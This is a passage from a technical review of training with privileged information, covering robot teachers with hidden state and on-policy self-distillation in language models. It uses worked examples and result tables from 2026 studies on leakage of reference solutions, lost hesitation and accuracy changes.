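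This approach could work poorly at the fork. The policy would first learn to ignore the sign, because it can see which exit is good. As that information disappears, reading the sign becomes useful, but by then the policy may almost never try it. This is less of a problem in mahjong, because opponents' discards reveal information about their tiles whether or not the program looks for it.

### When there is no reward to learn from

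All these methods need a reward, either for the student or for a teacher that is still learning. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, consider a student that has only recordings of an expert and a simulator without rewards. In their example, one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening has a reward of −1 and reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so a student that copies it opens a door without listening. Ignoring discounting, its average reward is −45, compared with 9 if it listened first.

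The recordings show that the expert wants gold and avoids tigers, but they don't show whether the penalty for listening is small or disastrous. The designer therefore has to supply a prior, a probability distribution over the penalty for exploring. The method infers the other rewards from the expert's behaviour, adds the designer's estimate for listening, and trains a policy to act as well as possible given the uncertainty about what is behind each door.

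The estimate is a multiple k of the largest reward. At the fork, where rewards run from −1 to 1, reading the sign and then leaving is worth 1 + k, and guessing is worth 0. Any k between −1 and 0 therefore makes the student read the sign once. A rough guess at k is enough here, but in the tiger experiments, students with a low k listened too little, and students with k = 1 never opened a door. Vuorio and colleagues also assume that the designer knows in advance which situations are safe to explore. In their tests, the student received the exact probabilities of the hidden states, which a real system would have to estimate.

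### What a restricted teacher can't supply

A restricted teacher has a reason to read the sign, but it still has to discover how. Suppose the sign is under a cover that opens only after one particular sequence of ten left or right moves. An unrestricted teacher has no reason to open the cover because it can already see the exits. A teacher that can't see the exits would benefit from opening it, but a random attempt has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of working, the same as for the student. If neither of them finds the sequence, the student has nothing to imitate. The teacher in the lava maze could adapt only because it could discover a way around.

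Restricting the teacher also slows its training, since it now has to learn to search as well as to act. Training can still be faster than learning from images, because privileged information often comes in a convenient form that a filtered teacher can use, such as 17 joint readings in place of a stack of images. In QuarterCheetah, RAIL took about four hours, compared with seven for reinforcement learning from images with the same amount of practice. The encoders were also reusable. After Mammadov and colleagues changed which objects earned a reward in the room task, they trained a new policy using only the teacher's view. Its student collected 83% of the objects, about the same as after full retraining.

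None of these methods prevents the policy from learning a hidden fact that never varies. RAIL's filter removes facts that vary while the student's view stays the same, but a filtered teacher can still learn a fixed fact from the reward, and the student receives the teacher's policy unchanged.

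## Language models taught by a copy of themselves that sees the answer

On-policy self-distillation turns a copy of the language model into a teacher by adding the answer to its prompt. This teacher needs no training of its own, unlike a robot's teacher, which usually has to be trained before it can teach.

### One round of training

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, developed the method for mathematics problems that come with worked solutions. Each round has four steps:

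1. The student sees only the problem and writes a response, which the program cuts off at 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher's prompt contains the problem, the worked solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The program then feeds it the student's response. The teacher writes nothing, but a single pass through the network gives its probability for every possible next token at every position.
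3. At each position, the program calculates the KL divergence of the teacher from the student. It then averages these over the response.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this average smaller. The teacher stays frozen as the model was before training, which Zhao and colleagues found more stable than letting it change with the student.

One of their sample problems asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. Suppose the student has written "f′(x) = 6x +" and gives a probability of 0.6 to the correct next token, "2", and 0.3 to "5". The teacher, which has the solution, gives these tokens 0.95 and 0.01. Robert and Qader show that the update moves the student's score for each token in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, so the score for "2" rises in proportion to 0.35 and the score for "5" falls in proportion to 0.29.

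This happens whichever token the student wrote. If it wrote "5", the teacher's later probabilities are based on a response that contains the mistake, so the student also learns what to do after an error. DAgger gave the camera-driven car the same advantage.

Zhao and colleagues found that stylistic words, such as those that connect one step of reasoning to the next, often had much larger divergences than numbers and operators. They therefore cap how much any one vocabulary item can add to the loss at each position. Without the cap, their smallest model's accuracy collapsed during training.

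The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. For GRPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, it shows the best result within 500 steps.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
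| 8 billion | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

Only the smallest model improved by much. Robert and Qader warn that picking the best checkpoint inflates such scores, and that a competition like AIME has only thirty questions. The method needed far less text than GRPO, using one short response per problem instead of eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens each. But Robert and Qader cite a comparison in which each self-distillation step took about twice as long as a GRPO step, so the time saved comes from needing fewer steps.

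### Feedback in place of a solution

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a closely related method called SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization). Its teacher sees feedback on the student's own attempt instead of a worked solution. In a programming task, for example, the training program runs the student's code and adds the error message to the teacher's prompt. The teacher can then often recognise which tokens caused the error and give them a lower probability. The teacher's weights also change during training. They are either a moving average of the student's weights or a mix of the student's current weights and the original ones.

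SDPO can also reverse the direction of the divergence. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives SDPO's loss as the divergence of the student from the teacher. The direction matters when the teacher acts on something the student can't see. In the direction that Zhao and colleagues use, the best student's probabilities are the ordinary average of the teacher's across the hidden possibilities. In the reverse direction, they are the geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. The geometric mean is small for any action that the teacher almost rules out under even one of those possibilities.

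Suppose the teacher at the fork with two exits takes the good exit 94.9% of the time, takes the bad one 0.1% of the time and reads the sign 5% of the time. With the ordinary average, the student also reads the sign 5% of the time. With the reverse direction, which uses the geometric mean, each exit gets √(0.949 × 0.001) ≈ 0.031 and the sign gets 0.05. After rescaling these values to sum to 1, the student reads the sign about 45% of the time. The reverse direction can therefore make a student more cautious than its teacher, provided the teacher gives the cautious action some probability.

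That doesn't make it better in practice. In the one comparison Zhao and colleagues report, their smallest model scored 36.7% on AIME 2025 before training. After 50 steps, it scored 43.9% with their direction and 37.5% with the reverse.

### References to a missing solution

Yang and colleagues argue that self-distillation is unsafe over longer training. Besides the model that cited a "reference solution" nobody had given it, they report three trends over 100 training steps:

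- The number of such references rose throughout.
- Accuracy on validation questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.
- The divergence between teacher and student fell briefly, then levelled off near its starting value.

When they used a larger, separate model as the teacher and showed it only the question, the divergence fell steadily.

They also tried passing on less of the teacher's output. In one variant, the student learned only from the teacher's most probable token at each position. In another, the loss covered only the student's own most probable token. References increased in both, fastest with the teacher's top token and slowest with the student's.

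### A floor of one bit

Yang and colleagues explain the stalled divergence with a short proof. Take one question and one partly written response. Let r be the solution shown to the teacher, P_T(v | r) the teacher's probability for token v, and P_S(v) the student's. The student can't see r, so its average loss over the solutions that might accompany the question is

L = E_r Σ_v P_T(v | r) log [P_T(v | r) / P_S(v)]

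Now let P̄(v) be the teacher's average probability for v over those solutions. Multiplying and dividing by P̄(v) inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

L = E_r Σ_v P_T(v | r) log [P_T(v | r) / P̄(v)] + E_r Σ_v P_T(v | r) log [P̄(v) / P_S(v)]

In the right-hand sum, only P_T(v | r) depends on r, and its average is P̄(v). That sum is therefore the KL divergence of the average teacher from the student. The student can bring it to zero by matching the average, as a robot student does when it can't recover the hidden state. The left-hand sum doesn't contain the student at all. It is, by definition, the mutual information between the solution and the teacher's next token. So:

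loss = achievable loss + mutual information

At the fork, r is the good exit, and the teacher always takes it. A student that matches the average teacher picks each side half the time. Its achievable loss is 0, and its entire loss of 1 bit is mutual information, because the teacher's move completely reveals the coin toss. A student that goes left 90% of the time has a loss of 1.74 bits, and training can remove only the 0.74 bits that are achievable loss. Once the student has read the sign, its history determines r, so the mutual information is 0 and the lowest possible loss is also 0.

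### From the floor to the weights

The proof is correct, but Yang and colleagues also conclude from it that the remaining loss drives the student to memorise solutions, and that this causes both the leakage and the falling accuracy.

The floor doesn't depend on the student's weights, so it can't affect the student's updates. Yang and colleagues accept this and show that the average update is the same as if the student were learning from the average teacher. Their argument therefore depends on individual updates, each of which also contains a part specific to the solution in that example. These parts average to zero, but Yang and colleagues say they need not cancel over a long run of training.

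When the student at the fork goes left with probability ½, an episode with a good left exit raises its score for left in proportion to ½, and an episode with a good right exit lowers it by the same amount. If several good left exits in a row bring the probability to 0.6, the next push is 0.4 upwards or 0.6 downwards, so on average the student moves back towards ½. The probability therefore jitters around the right value, but the jitter contains no information about the next coin toss. In a large network, such jitter might well damage accuracy, especially with big steps, and Yang and colleagues trained self-distillation with ten times the learning rate they used for GRPO.

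Ordinary language-model training also leaves some prediction error, because no model can predict every next word of a book. Each update makes the word that actually came next more likely, so the model can memorise text, most easily when the same passage appears repeatedly.

Memorising solutions also needs repetition, and the questions may not have been repeated. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues used 256 questions per step from a set of about 123,000. If they used the same settings to measure the three trends, 100 steps took 25,600 questions, so no question had to appear twice. Accuracy was already falling after about 5,000 questions. A stored solution doesn't lower the loss on a question that never appears again, and it isn't obvious why it would lower accuracy on validation questions. The attack by Lu and colleagues detected traces of individual training records in models with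 privileged teachers, so some storage is likely, but this doesn't show that storage caused the decline.

The floor is also a poor measure of leakage, because it measures the information that the student has not obtained. A student at the one-bit floor has no information about which exit is good. If it memorised the good exit at a numbered fork, its loss there would drop below one bit. A secret that never varied would have a floor of 0, even though the student could learn all of it. The divergence should therefore level off for a student that has learned the average teacher and no hidden answers.

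Mathematics problems may not even have such a floor. Each question in the training set comes with one fixed solution, so strictly speaking the question determines r and the mutual information is zero. Yang and colleagues reply that a question has many valid solutions and that the student can't tell which one the teacher has. This is convincing for the wording of a solution but less so for the final answer, which a better student can work out for itself.

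### What the phrase counts measure

In Zhao and colleagues' method, the teacher's prompt introduces the solution with the words "Here is a reference solution". This makes the teacher likely to give some probability to phrases like "the reference solution says", whatever the solution contains. Suppose it gives such a phrase a probability of 5% at some point in every response. The average teacher then also gives it 5%, and a student that matches the average perfectly will write it 5% of the time, even though the student sees no reference solution. The phrase has no mutual information with r, because its probability is the same for every solution. In the decomposition, it belongs to the achievable loss, the part that Yang and colleagues consider beneficial.

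Rising counts of the phrase could therefore just mean that the student is learning what its loss asks for. The paper doesn't define what it counted as a leak, so its counts can't separate this from disclosed answers. Two experiments could:

- Change the teacher's prompt to call the solution "the blue notebook". If trained models start citing a blue notebook, the phrase comes from the prompt's wording.
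- On training questions, compare what the model says the reference contains with what it really contained. Agreement would indicate a leaked answer only if it were more frequent than in a model trained without the teacher.

The habit may still lower accuracy even when it leaks nothing, but some evidence suggests the effect isn't always large. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, noticed that a few tokens referring to the privileged information, such as "hint", had very high divergences. They added a penalty for using those tokens often and found that it made little difference to final performance. Their final runs all included the penalty, so we can't tell from them how common the words would have become without it.

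### Letting the reward set the direction

Yang and colleagues propose a method called RLSD (short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and self-distillation). The reward determines whether training makes a response's tokens more or less likely, and the teacher only adjusts by how much. For each question:

1. The student writes eight responses, and a grader marks each one right or wrong.
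2. As in GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage A, positive for a right response and negative for a wrong one.
3. The program finds the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each token the student wrote. In a right response, the token's weight w is the teacher's probability divided by the student's. In a wrong one, it is the student's divided by the teacher's.
4. The program limits w to between 0.8 and 1.2 and multiplies A by (1 − λ) + λw. The setting λ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 over the first 50 steps.

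Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6. In a correct response, w is 3, which the limit reduces to 1.2, so the token gets 1.1 times the usual credit. In an incorrect response, w is ⅓, which the limit raises to 0.8, so the token gets 0.9 times the usual blame. Pure self-distillation would make this token more likely in both cases.

This would keep the student reading the sign at the fork. The teacher almost never reads it because it already sees which exit is good, so when the student reads the sign and succeeds, w falls to its lower limit. Reading the sign then gets 10% less credit than under GRPO, but training still makes it more likely, whereas training the student to copy the teacher would eliminate it.

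Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text, and tested it on five benchmarks:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.49% |
| GRPO | 53.86% |
| Self-distillation | 52.49% |
| SDPO | 52.74% |
| GRPO and self-distillation losses added together | 52.91% |
| RLSD | 56.18% |

RLSD beat GRPO on all five benchmarks, and its teacher needed only the final answer, not a worked solution. The size of the gain is surprising, because RLSD never changes a token's credit by more than 10% and becomes ordinary GRPO after step 50. The table doesn't report the variation across repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of the 2.3-point difference is due to chance.

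Yang and colleagues also claim a proof that RLSD can't leak, because the teacher never changes the sign of a token's advantage. This doesn't follow. Suppose "so" and "thus" would serve equally well at some point in a response. The student uses each half the time, and half its responses are right either way, so A is +1 or −1 equally often. The reward favours neither word. But suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "thus" 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the advantages are:

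| | Right response | Wrong response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | +1.10 | −0.92 | +0.09 |
| "thus" | +0.90 | −1.10 | −0.10 |

Training therefore moves the student towards the teacher's preferred word, even though the reward sets the sign of every advantage. A privileged critic used as a baseline doesn't have this effect, because its prediction is the same whichever token the student chooses. If "so" were a phrase like "the reference solution", RLSD would encourage that too. The limits on w and λ keep the push small and end it after 50 steps, so RLSD is much safer than copying the teacher, but it could still leak information. The paper counts references to a missing solution for self-distillation and its variants, but not for RLSD.

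### Results that disagree

Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026) found in *CEPO* that self-distillation left models worse than before training. A 2-billion-parameter model's average score on five image-reasoning benchmarks fell from 39.7% to 35.0%, and a 4-billion-parameter model's fell from 58.4% to 56.2%. With SDPO, the averages fell to 35.7% and 55.8%. The paper's text says both methods scored below the original model on four of the five benchmarks, but its table differs slightly. In the table, both methods lowered the smaller model's scores on all five. For the larger model, SDPO scored lower on all five, while self-distillation scored lower on three, the same on one and higher on one.

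Heakl and colleagues take this as confirmation that answers leaked, but they measured only accuracy. GRPO, which uses no teacher, also lowered the larger model's average, to 57.4%, so part of the decline may come from the training set-up.

Their own method, CEPO, modifies RLSD. They point out that a high ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's doesn't distinguish a decisive step from a filler word that any answer would make more likely. CEPO therefore replaces the student's probability with that of a second teacher, which sees a wrong answer taken from one of the student's failed responses. A token in a correct response gets extra credit if the right answer makes it more likely than the wrong answer does. CEPO had the best average for each model, 43.4% and 60.6%, though its learning rate was five times that of the other methods. RLSD did less well here than in Yang and colleagues'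 experiments, scoring slightly below GRPO on the smaller model and only 0.2 points above the untrained model on the larger one.

Penaloza and colleagues report much better results for a version of self-distillation that still rewards the student for succeeding at the task, but subtracts a penalty for diverging from the teacher. They trained models to plan trips and to handle simulated customer-service requests in the τ-Bench benchmark. The privileged information was a stronger model's actions in successful runs, without its reasoning.

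The table compares the four sets of experiments. Changes are in percentage points relative to the model before training, with smaller models first. The changes reported by Penaloza and colleagues are for the retail part of τ-Bench.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Heakl and colleagues | Penaloza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Mathematics in text | Reasoning with images | Geometry with images | Customer service |
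| Model sizes (billions) | 1.7, 4, 8 | 8 | 2, 4 | 4, 8 |
| What the teacher saw | Worked solution | Worked solution | Final answer | Another model's actions |
| Reward used alongside the teacher | No | No | No | Yes |
| Change with self-distillation | +5.4, +0.2, +1.6 | +1.0 | −4.8, −2.1 | +18.1, +24.0 |
| Change with reinforcement learning alone | +0.6, +1.5, +2.2 | +2.4 | +1.4, −0.9 | +10.2, +20.6 |

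Several differences could explain why self-distillation helped slightly in one study of images and hurt in the other. One is that Heakl and colleagues let the teacher change with the student at every step, although Zhao and colleagues had frozen theirs to keep training stable. Yang and colleagues predict trouble when the teacher changes this way. Teacher and student share weights, so an update that makes the model more sensitive to the solution also makes the next round's teacher depend more on the solution. A frozen teacher avoids this feedback, but the student has nothing more to learn once it matches that teacher's average.

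The teachers also saw different information, and the amount a solution reveals affects whether the student stops deliberating. The training step at which the models were scored may matter too. Yang and colleagues don't give that step for the self-distillation score in their table, and if a method peaks after 10 to 20 steps, an early score could be above the untrained model's and a late one below it.

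Memorising solutions probably does not explain the losses that Heakl and colleagues found. They trained the model for 50 steps with 32 problems per step, or 1,600 problems from a set of 3,000, so it had little or no chance to see a problem twice.

Keeping the reward isn't enough to explain the good results on τ-Bench either, because Yang and colleagues also combined the two signals by adding their losses, and the result was worse than GRPO alone. A more likely reason is that the τ-Bench models had far more to gain from the hidden information. The 8-billion-parameter model completed only 3.4% of the retail tasks before training, so it rarely had a success to learn from. The hidden information was a record of actions by a stronger model, which had faced the same kind of task without privileged information. The record therefore includes the searches that model needed, such as looking up a customer's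 account before changing an order. A teacher that sees only the answer has no such example of how to find the information.

The method didn't always help. After training on τ-Bench, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse than before on a set of unfamiliar search tasks. A model from a different family, which had first learned from the stronger model's full reasoning, completed fewer of the retail tasks with self-distillation (14.5%) than with reinforcement learning alone (16.3%).

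Penaloza and colleagues got their best retail results with another method, π-Distill, in which the teacher writes the responses and the student learns from them. The two share all their weights. The teacher receives the task's reward minus a penalty for diverging from the student. Messikommer and colleagues similarly penalized robot teachers for being hard to copy. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.7% to 31.1% on the retail tasks, depending on how the training balanced the two roles, compared with 27.3% for self-distillation.

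The divergence between teacher and student can disappear without helping the student. In one failed experiment, Penaloza and colleagues trained only the teacher and gave it just the names of the tools to use. Its divergence from the student soon fell almost to zero. The teacher had learned to ignore the privileged information, and the student ended up worse than with reinforcement learning alone.

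## What the teacher should be shown

A teacher that sees a worked solution has little need to hesitate, and its student can learn to check its work and backtrack less. Several experiments in 2026 measured this effect and tested whether showing the teacher different information avoids it.

### A teacher with nothing to doubt

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model different amounts of help with 100 mathematics problems that it solved at most half the time. They counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

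| What the model saw | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning behind it | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses explain only part of the drop in doubt words, because the rate also fell, from 14 per 1,000 tokens when the model saw only the problem to 4.7 when it saw the full solution.

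Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the responses without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in view. Wrong answers can't explain the larger drop, because every response in both sets was correct. But the helped responses were only a sixth as long, so the experiment can't show whether the cause was fewer expressions of doubt or shorter responses. An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), fine-tuned four models on their own reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed. All four got worse, and the strongest fell from 50% to 30% on AIME 2024, or from 15 questions to 9.

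On-policy training did similar damage. SDPO with a teacher that saw the full solution cut the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 accuracy by about 40% in relative terms, while GRPO raised it slightly. Leaving the reasoning out of the teacher's solution made the drop smaller. These runs used a frozen teacher. Slowly updating the teacher towards the student made responses even shorter and accuracy worse, which is the feedback Yang and colleagues had predicted.

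To test whether losing doubt words causes harm, Kim and colleagues trained a model with GRPO but gave every doubt word an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt can do damage, but it doesn't show how much of SDPO's damage comes from that, since the ten words they penalized don't cover every way of expressing doubt.

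The habit is more useful for some tasks than others. In chemistry, SDPO shortened responses and improved accuracy, but the dataset has only six main types of problem, and the test questions are of the same types. When Kim and colleagues trained on 128 mathematics questions or fewer, SDPO also learned those questions quickly, with responses up to eight times shorter. On new problems, the students trained on the fewest questions did worst, and even the student trained on the full set of 14,000 scored below the untrained model.

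### Losses in models that think at length

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) took five models already trained to write a long deliberation before answering and trained them further with teachers that saw full worked solutions. Average accuracy on three competitions fell for all five models. The smallest model dropped from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%, and the least affected dropped from 61.2% to 60.4%.

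A control experiment isolated the effect of the hidden information. A larger model replaced the self-teacher, and the smallest student improved to 39.2% when this teacher saw only the problem but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solution. Training responses were limited to 4,096 tokens in both cases, so their short length can't be the whole explanation.

The damage depended on the token limit for each response. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. At 32,000 tokens and above, they did the same or worse, because the originals kept improving with more tokens and the trained models lost that advantage.

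Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause at branching points, where reasoning could go several ways. They defined these as positions where no token had a probability of 25% or more. Showing a thinking model the full solution cut the typical share of branching points from about 8.3% to 3.5%. In a model trained to answer without long deliberation, the share stayed near 6%, which may be why self-distillation harms such models less.

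### What one "wait" is worth

The teacher's influence on a token the student has written comes down to one number:

log P(token | problem, solution, text so far) − log P(token | problem, text so far)

*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Guobin Shen et al., 2026) identifies this as the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution. Its average is the mutual information that limits how low the student's loss can go. By Bayes' rule, the pointwise value also measures how much the token raises the probability of that particular solution, so a token gets credit for pointing towards the solution the teacher holds.

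Suppose the student gives "so" a probability of 0.3 and "wait" 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.01. The scores are log(0.6/0.3) = +0.69 and log(0.01/0.1) = −2.30. "Wait" scores much lower because someone about to reconsider is less likely to be following the solution. In one response that Kaur and colleagues examined, the student hesitated before reaching the right answer. The teacher with the solution scored one "but" at −12.7, which means it gave the word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did.

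The score strictly equals mutual information only if the model's behavior without a solution matches the average of its behavior over all the solutions it might have been given. Real models also react to the wording of the teacher's prompt and to the mere presence of a reference, so part of the score is unrelated to the problem.

Other results make it doubtful that lost hesitation explains most of the damage. Across the five models Kaur and colleagues studied, words for checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, but words for backtracking fell only from 6.45 to 6.29. The researchers say they haven't established the cause. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, also found that thinking models lost accuracy, from 53.5% to 50.7% on average, yet their responses became 18% longer. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What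 Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that informed teachers marked down words like "wait" whether the training helped or harmed the student. Relaxing the loss on those words barely changed the student's use of them.

### Answers, hints and critiques

If a full solution can do harm, a designer might show the teacher less. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of help, keeping the rest of the training the same for each model size. The teacher saw the full solution, the bare answer, the name of a method, a description of the problem that favoured no method, or only the problem's category. The last three averaged 39, 25 and 18 tokens, compared with 657 for the solution, and almost none of these hints gave away the answer.

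The table gives average accuracy on three competitions, using each model's best checkpoint for each competition.

| What the teacher saw | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Named method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Neutral description | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
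| Answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The differences between kinds of help are small, but some were consistent across repeated runs. Tian and colleagues repeated the runs for the solution, the description and the category three times. Averaged over all checkpoints, the description and the category each beat the solution in every run with the two larger models, by about 1 point at 4 billion parameters and half a point at 8 billion. With the smallest model, the solution was slightly ahead. In the larger models, the two short hints also led to less backtracking than the full solution did, so preserving hesitation does not explain their advantage.

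In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher scores a student's attempt while seeing a critique written for that attempt. A critic model receives the reference answer and the attempt, and marks each step as correct or incorrect. If the reasoning is sound, the critic follows it. If not, it copies the correct steps and replaces the wrong claim with a correct one in the student's style. The paper reports that students trained this way scored 5.27 percentage points higher than students whose teacher saw the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than students trained with GRPO.

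The reason appears to be where the teacher disagrees with the student. A teacher shown somebody else's solution changes its probabilities throughout the response, including at steps the student got right, while a teacher shown the aligned critique changes them mainly at the mistake. The critic also adds its own judgement of where the mistake is, so some of the gain may come from that judgement rather than from the form of the feedback.

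Yu and colleagues compared five kinds of help for a stronger model teaching a weaker one. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, students scored 63.0% when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5% when it had the answer, and 71.3% when it had hints that outlined the steps without carrying them out. The teacher in this study knew more than the student even without help, so the ranking may not carry over to self-distillation.

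This ranking isn't universal. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) gave a self-teacher three to five bullet points on the method, without working or an answer. Its student scored 31.1% on AIME 2024, while a student whose teacher saw the ordinary solution scored 61.1%. The best student, at 69.4%, had a teacher that saw a complete reasoning trace written by a copy of the same model. One likely reason these results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues is that Tian's teachers did their scoring in a mode meant for long deliberation. Shrestha and Tessier's teacher was set to answer directly, and may have been unable to turn a vague hint into useful guidance.

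### Solutions to the wrong problem

The most surprising success in the comparison by Tian and colleagues is the category hint. Knowing that a problem is about counting, for example, gives the teacher almost no information beyond the problem itself, so the hidden content may not be what taught the student. Three groups tested this in 2026 by removing the reference or replacing it with something useless.

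Shrestha and Tessier used Qwen3, a family of models that can either think at length or answer directly. The student always answered directly, in both training and testing. The table gives its average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Direct teacher, right solution | Direct teacher, another problem's solution | Thinking teacher, right solution | Thinking teacher, no solution |
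|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 25.3% | 24.4% | 34.3% | 36.1% | 32.0% |
| 4 billion | 35.2% | 37.3% | 44.5% | 57.5% | 48.5% |
| 8 billion | 35.6% | 59.5% | 67.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% |

At every size, a direct teacher worked better when shown a solution to the wrong problem than when shown the right solution. Without a reference, this teacher would start out identical to the student and have nothing to teach, so the gain must come from how the extra text changes the teacher's behaviour. That text includes an instruction to "explore different approaches" and to backtrack when something fails. Unlike a teacher with the right solution, one with an irrelevant solution needs to explore. This explanation would fit Kim and colleagues' account, but nobody has tested it.

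With a thinking teacher, the right solution raised scores by 4 points for the smallest model and 9 for the middle one, but lowered them by 1 for the largest. In a similar experiment with science questions, it had no clear benefit at any size. Each figure comes from a single training run. The students of direct teachers were also tested with a setting that discourages repetition, but the untrained models were not, so the students' gains over the untrained models are less certain than the differences between the two kinds of reference.

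Most of these students' gains came from abilities the model already had. Before training, the largest model averaged 19% on the three competitions when it answered directly and 62.5% when it was allowed to think. Training with a thinking teacher makes the model's direct answers more like those it gives after thinking. When Shrestha and Tessier switched thinking on for testing, the students trained with the solution scored 64.45% and those trained without it scored 64.35%.

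Zhang and colleagues controlled the content of the references more tightly. For each of 5,319 problems, they prepared six references that all ended in the same answer but ranged from the answer alone to a complete reasoning trace of about 4,900 tokens. The teacher was in thinking mode, while the student answered directly during training but was allowed to think during the tests. A 1.7-billion-parameter student gained 1.8 points when the teacher saw no reference, 1.7 when it saw an answer from another problem, 2.4 when it saw the right answer, 3.1 when it saw a polished solution, and 2.4 when it saw the complete trace.

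Distillation scored perhaps 1.3 points higher with a polished solution than without one (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), but the difference was no longer significant once Zhang and colleagues corrected for testing six references. In a second model, SmolLM3, the complete trace added 2 points halfway through training, but by the end every version scored below the untrained model.

The student's responses in training mattered more than the information shown to the teacher. When Zhang and colleagues' students practised on long deliberations instead of short direct answers, the gains turned into losses with all three references they tried. This fits the losses Kaur and colleagues found. The 4-billion-parameter model in their study kept its accuracy when it practised without deliberating.

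Li and colleagues removed the advantage of a thinking teacher by putting teacher and student in the same mode. They then averaged results over five models:

| What the teacher saw | Training responses up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 points | −1.0 |
| Another problem and its solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Showing the teacher the right solution instead of an irrelevant one improved results by 1.6 points when responses were short, and by almost nothing when they were longer. Wrong answers did no worse than right ones. On a set of problems with whole-number answers, the smallest model rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when its teacher saw correct answers, and to between 40.8% and 42.2% when its teacher saw false ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think, from another model family, fell from 63.5% to between 56.9% and 58.9%, whether its teacher saw correct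 or false answers.

The three groups agree that an improvement after self-distillation doesn't show that the student learned from the reference, and that a longer reference isn't reliably a better one. They disagree about when the right reference helps. The largest benefit, 9 points, came from pairing a thinking teacher with a student tested without thinking, which had the most room to improve. The results conflict more sharply when the teacher is shown only the answer. Compared with showing a full solution, this did less harm in the experiments of Kaur and colleagues, made almost no difference to the two larger models tested by Tian and colleagues, and was at least 4 points worse in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

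These controls also weaken the idea that stronger signals teach more. Li and colleagues measured how far each reference moved the teacher's probabilities before training. An irrelevant solution moved them half as far as the right one, and the answer alone moved them about a seventh as far. Yet the answer alone led to the worst students, so something other than the size of the teacher's disagreement must have harmed them.

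### Following the teacher part of the way

Other methods keep the informed teacher but limit how closely the student follows it. Robert and Qader describe one called AR-OPD, which splits the teacher's target in two. The program first shows the teacher only the first half of a worked solution, without the answer. The resulting probabilities, called the anchor, are something the student has a fair chance of matching. The program then shows the teacher everything, and treats the difference between the two sets of probabilities as a residual. The student's target is

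q = anchor + λ × (fully informed teacher − anchor), with λ = 0.6

If the anchor gives "wait" a probability of 0.20 and the fully informed teacher gives it 0.01, the target is 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.086. The student learns to hesitate less without stopping altogether. In the experiments, the number of shortcuts fell by more than 20%.

The formula mixes 40% of the anchor with 60% of the informed teacher, so the choice of λ matters a lot. At the fork with two exits, suppose the anchor reads the sign and the informed teacher walks straight to the good exit. A student that matches the mixture reads the sign 40% of the time and otherwise guesses, which earns 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. It would earn 0 by copying the informed teacher and 0.8 by copying the anchor. In mathematics, the residual presumably also contains useful corrections, which is the reason to keep some of it.

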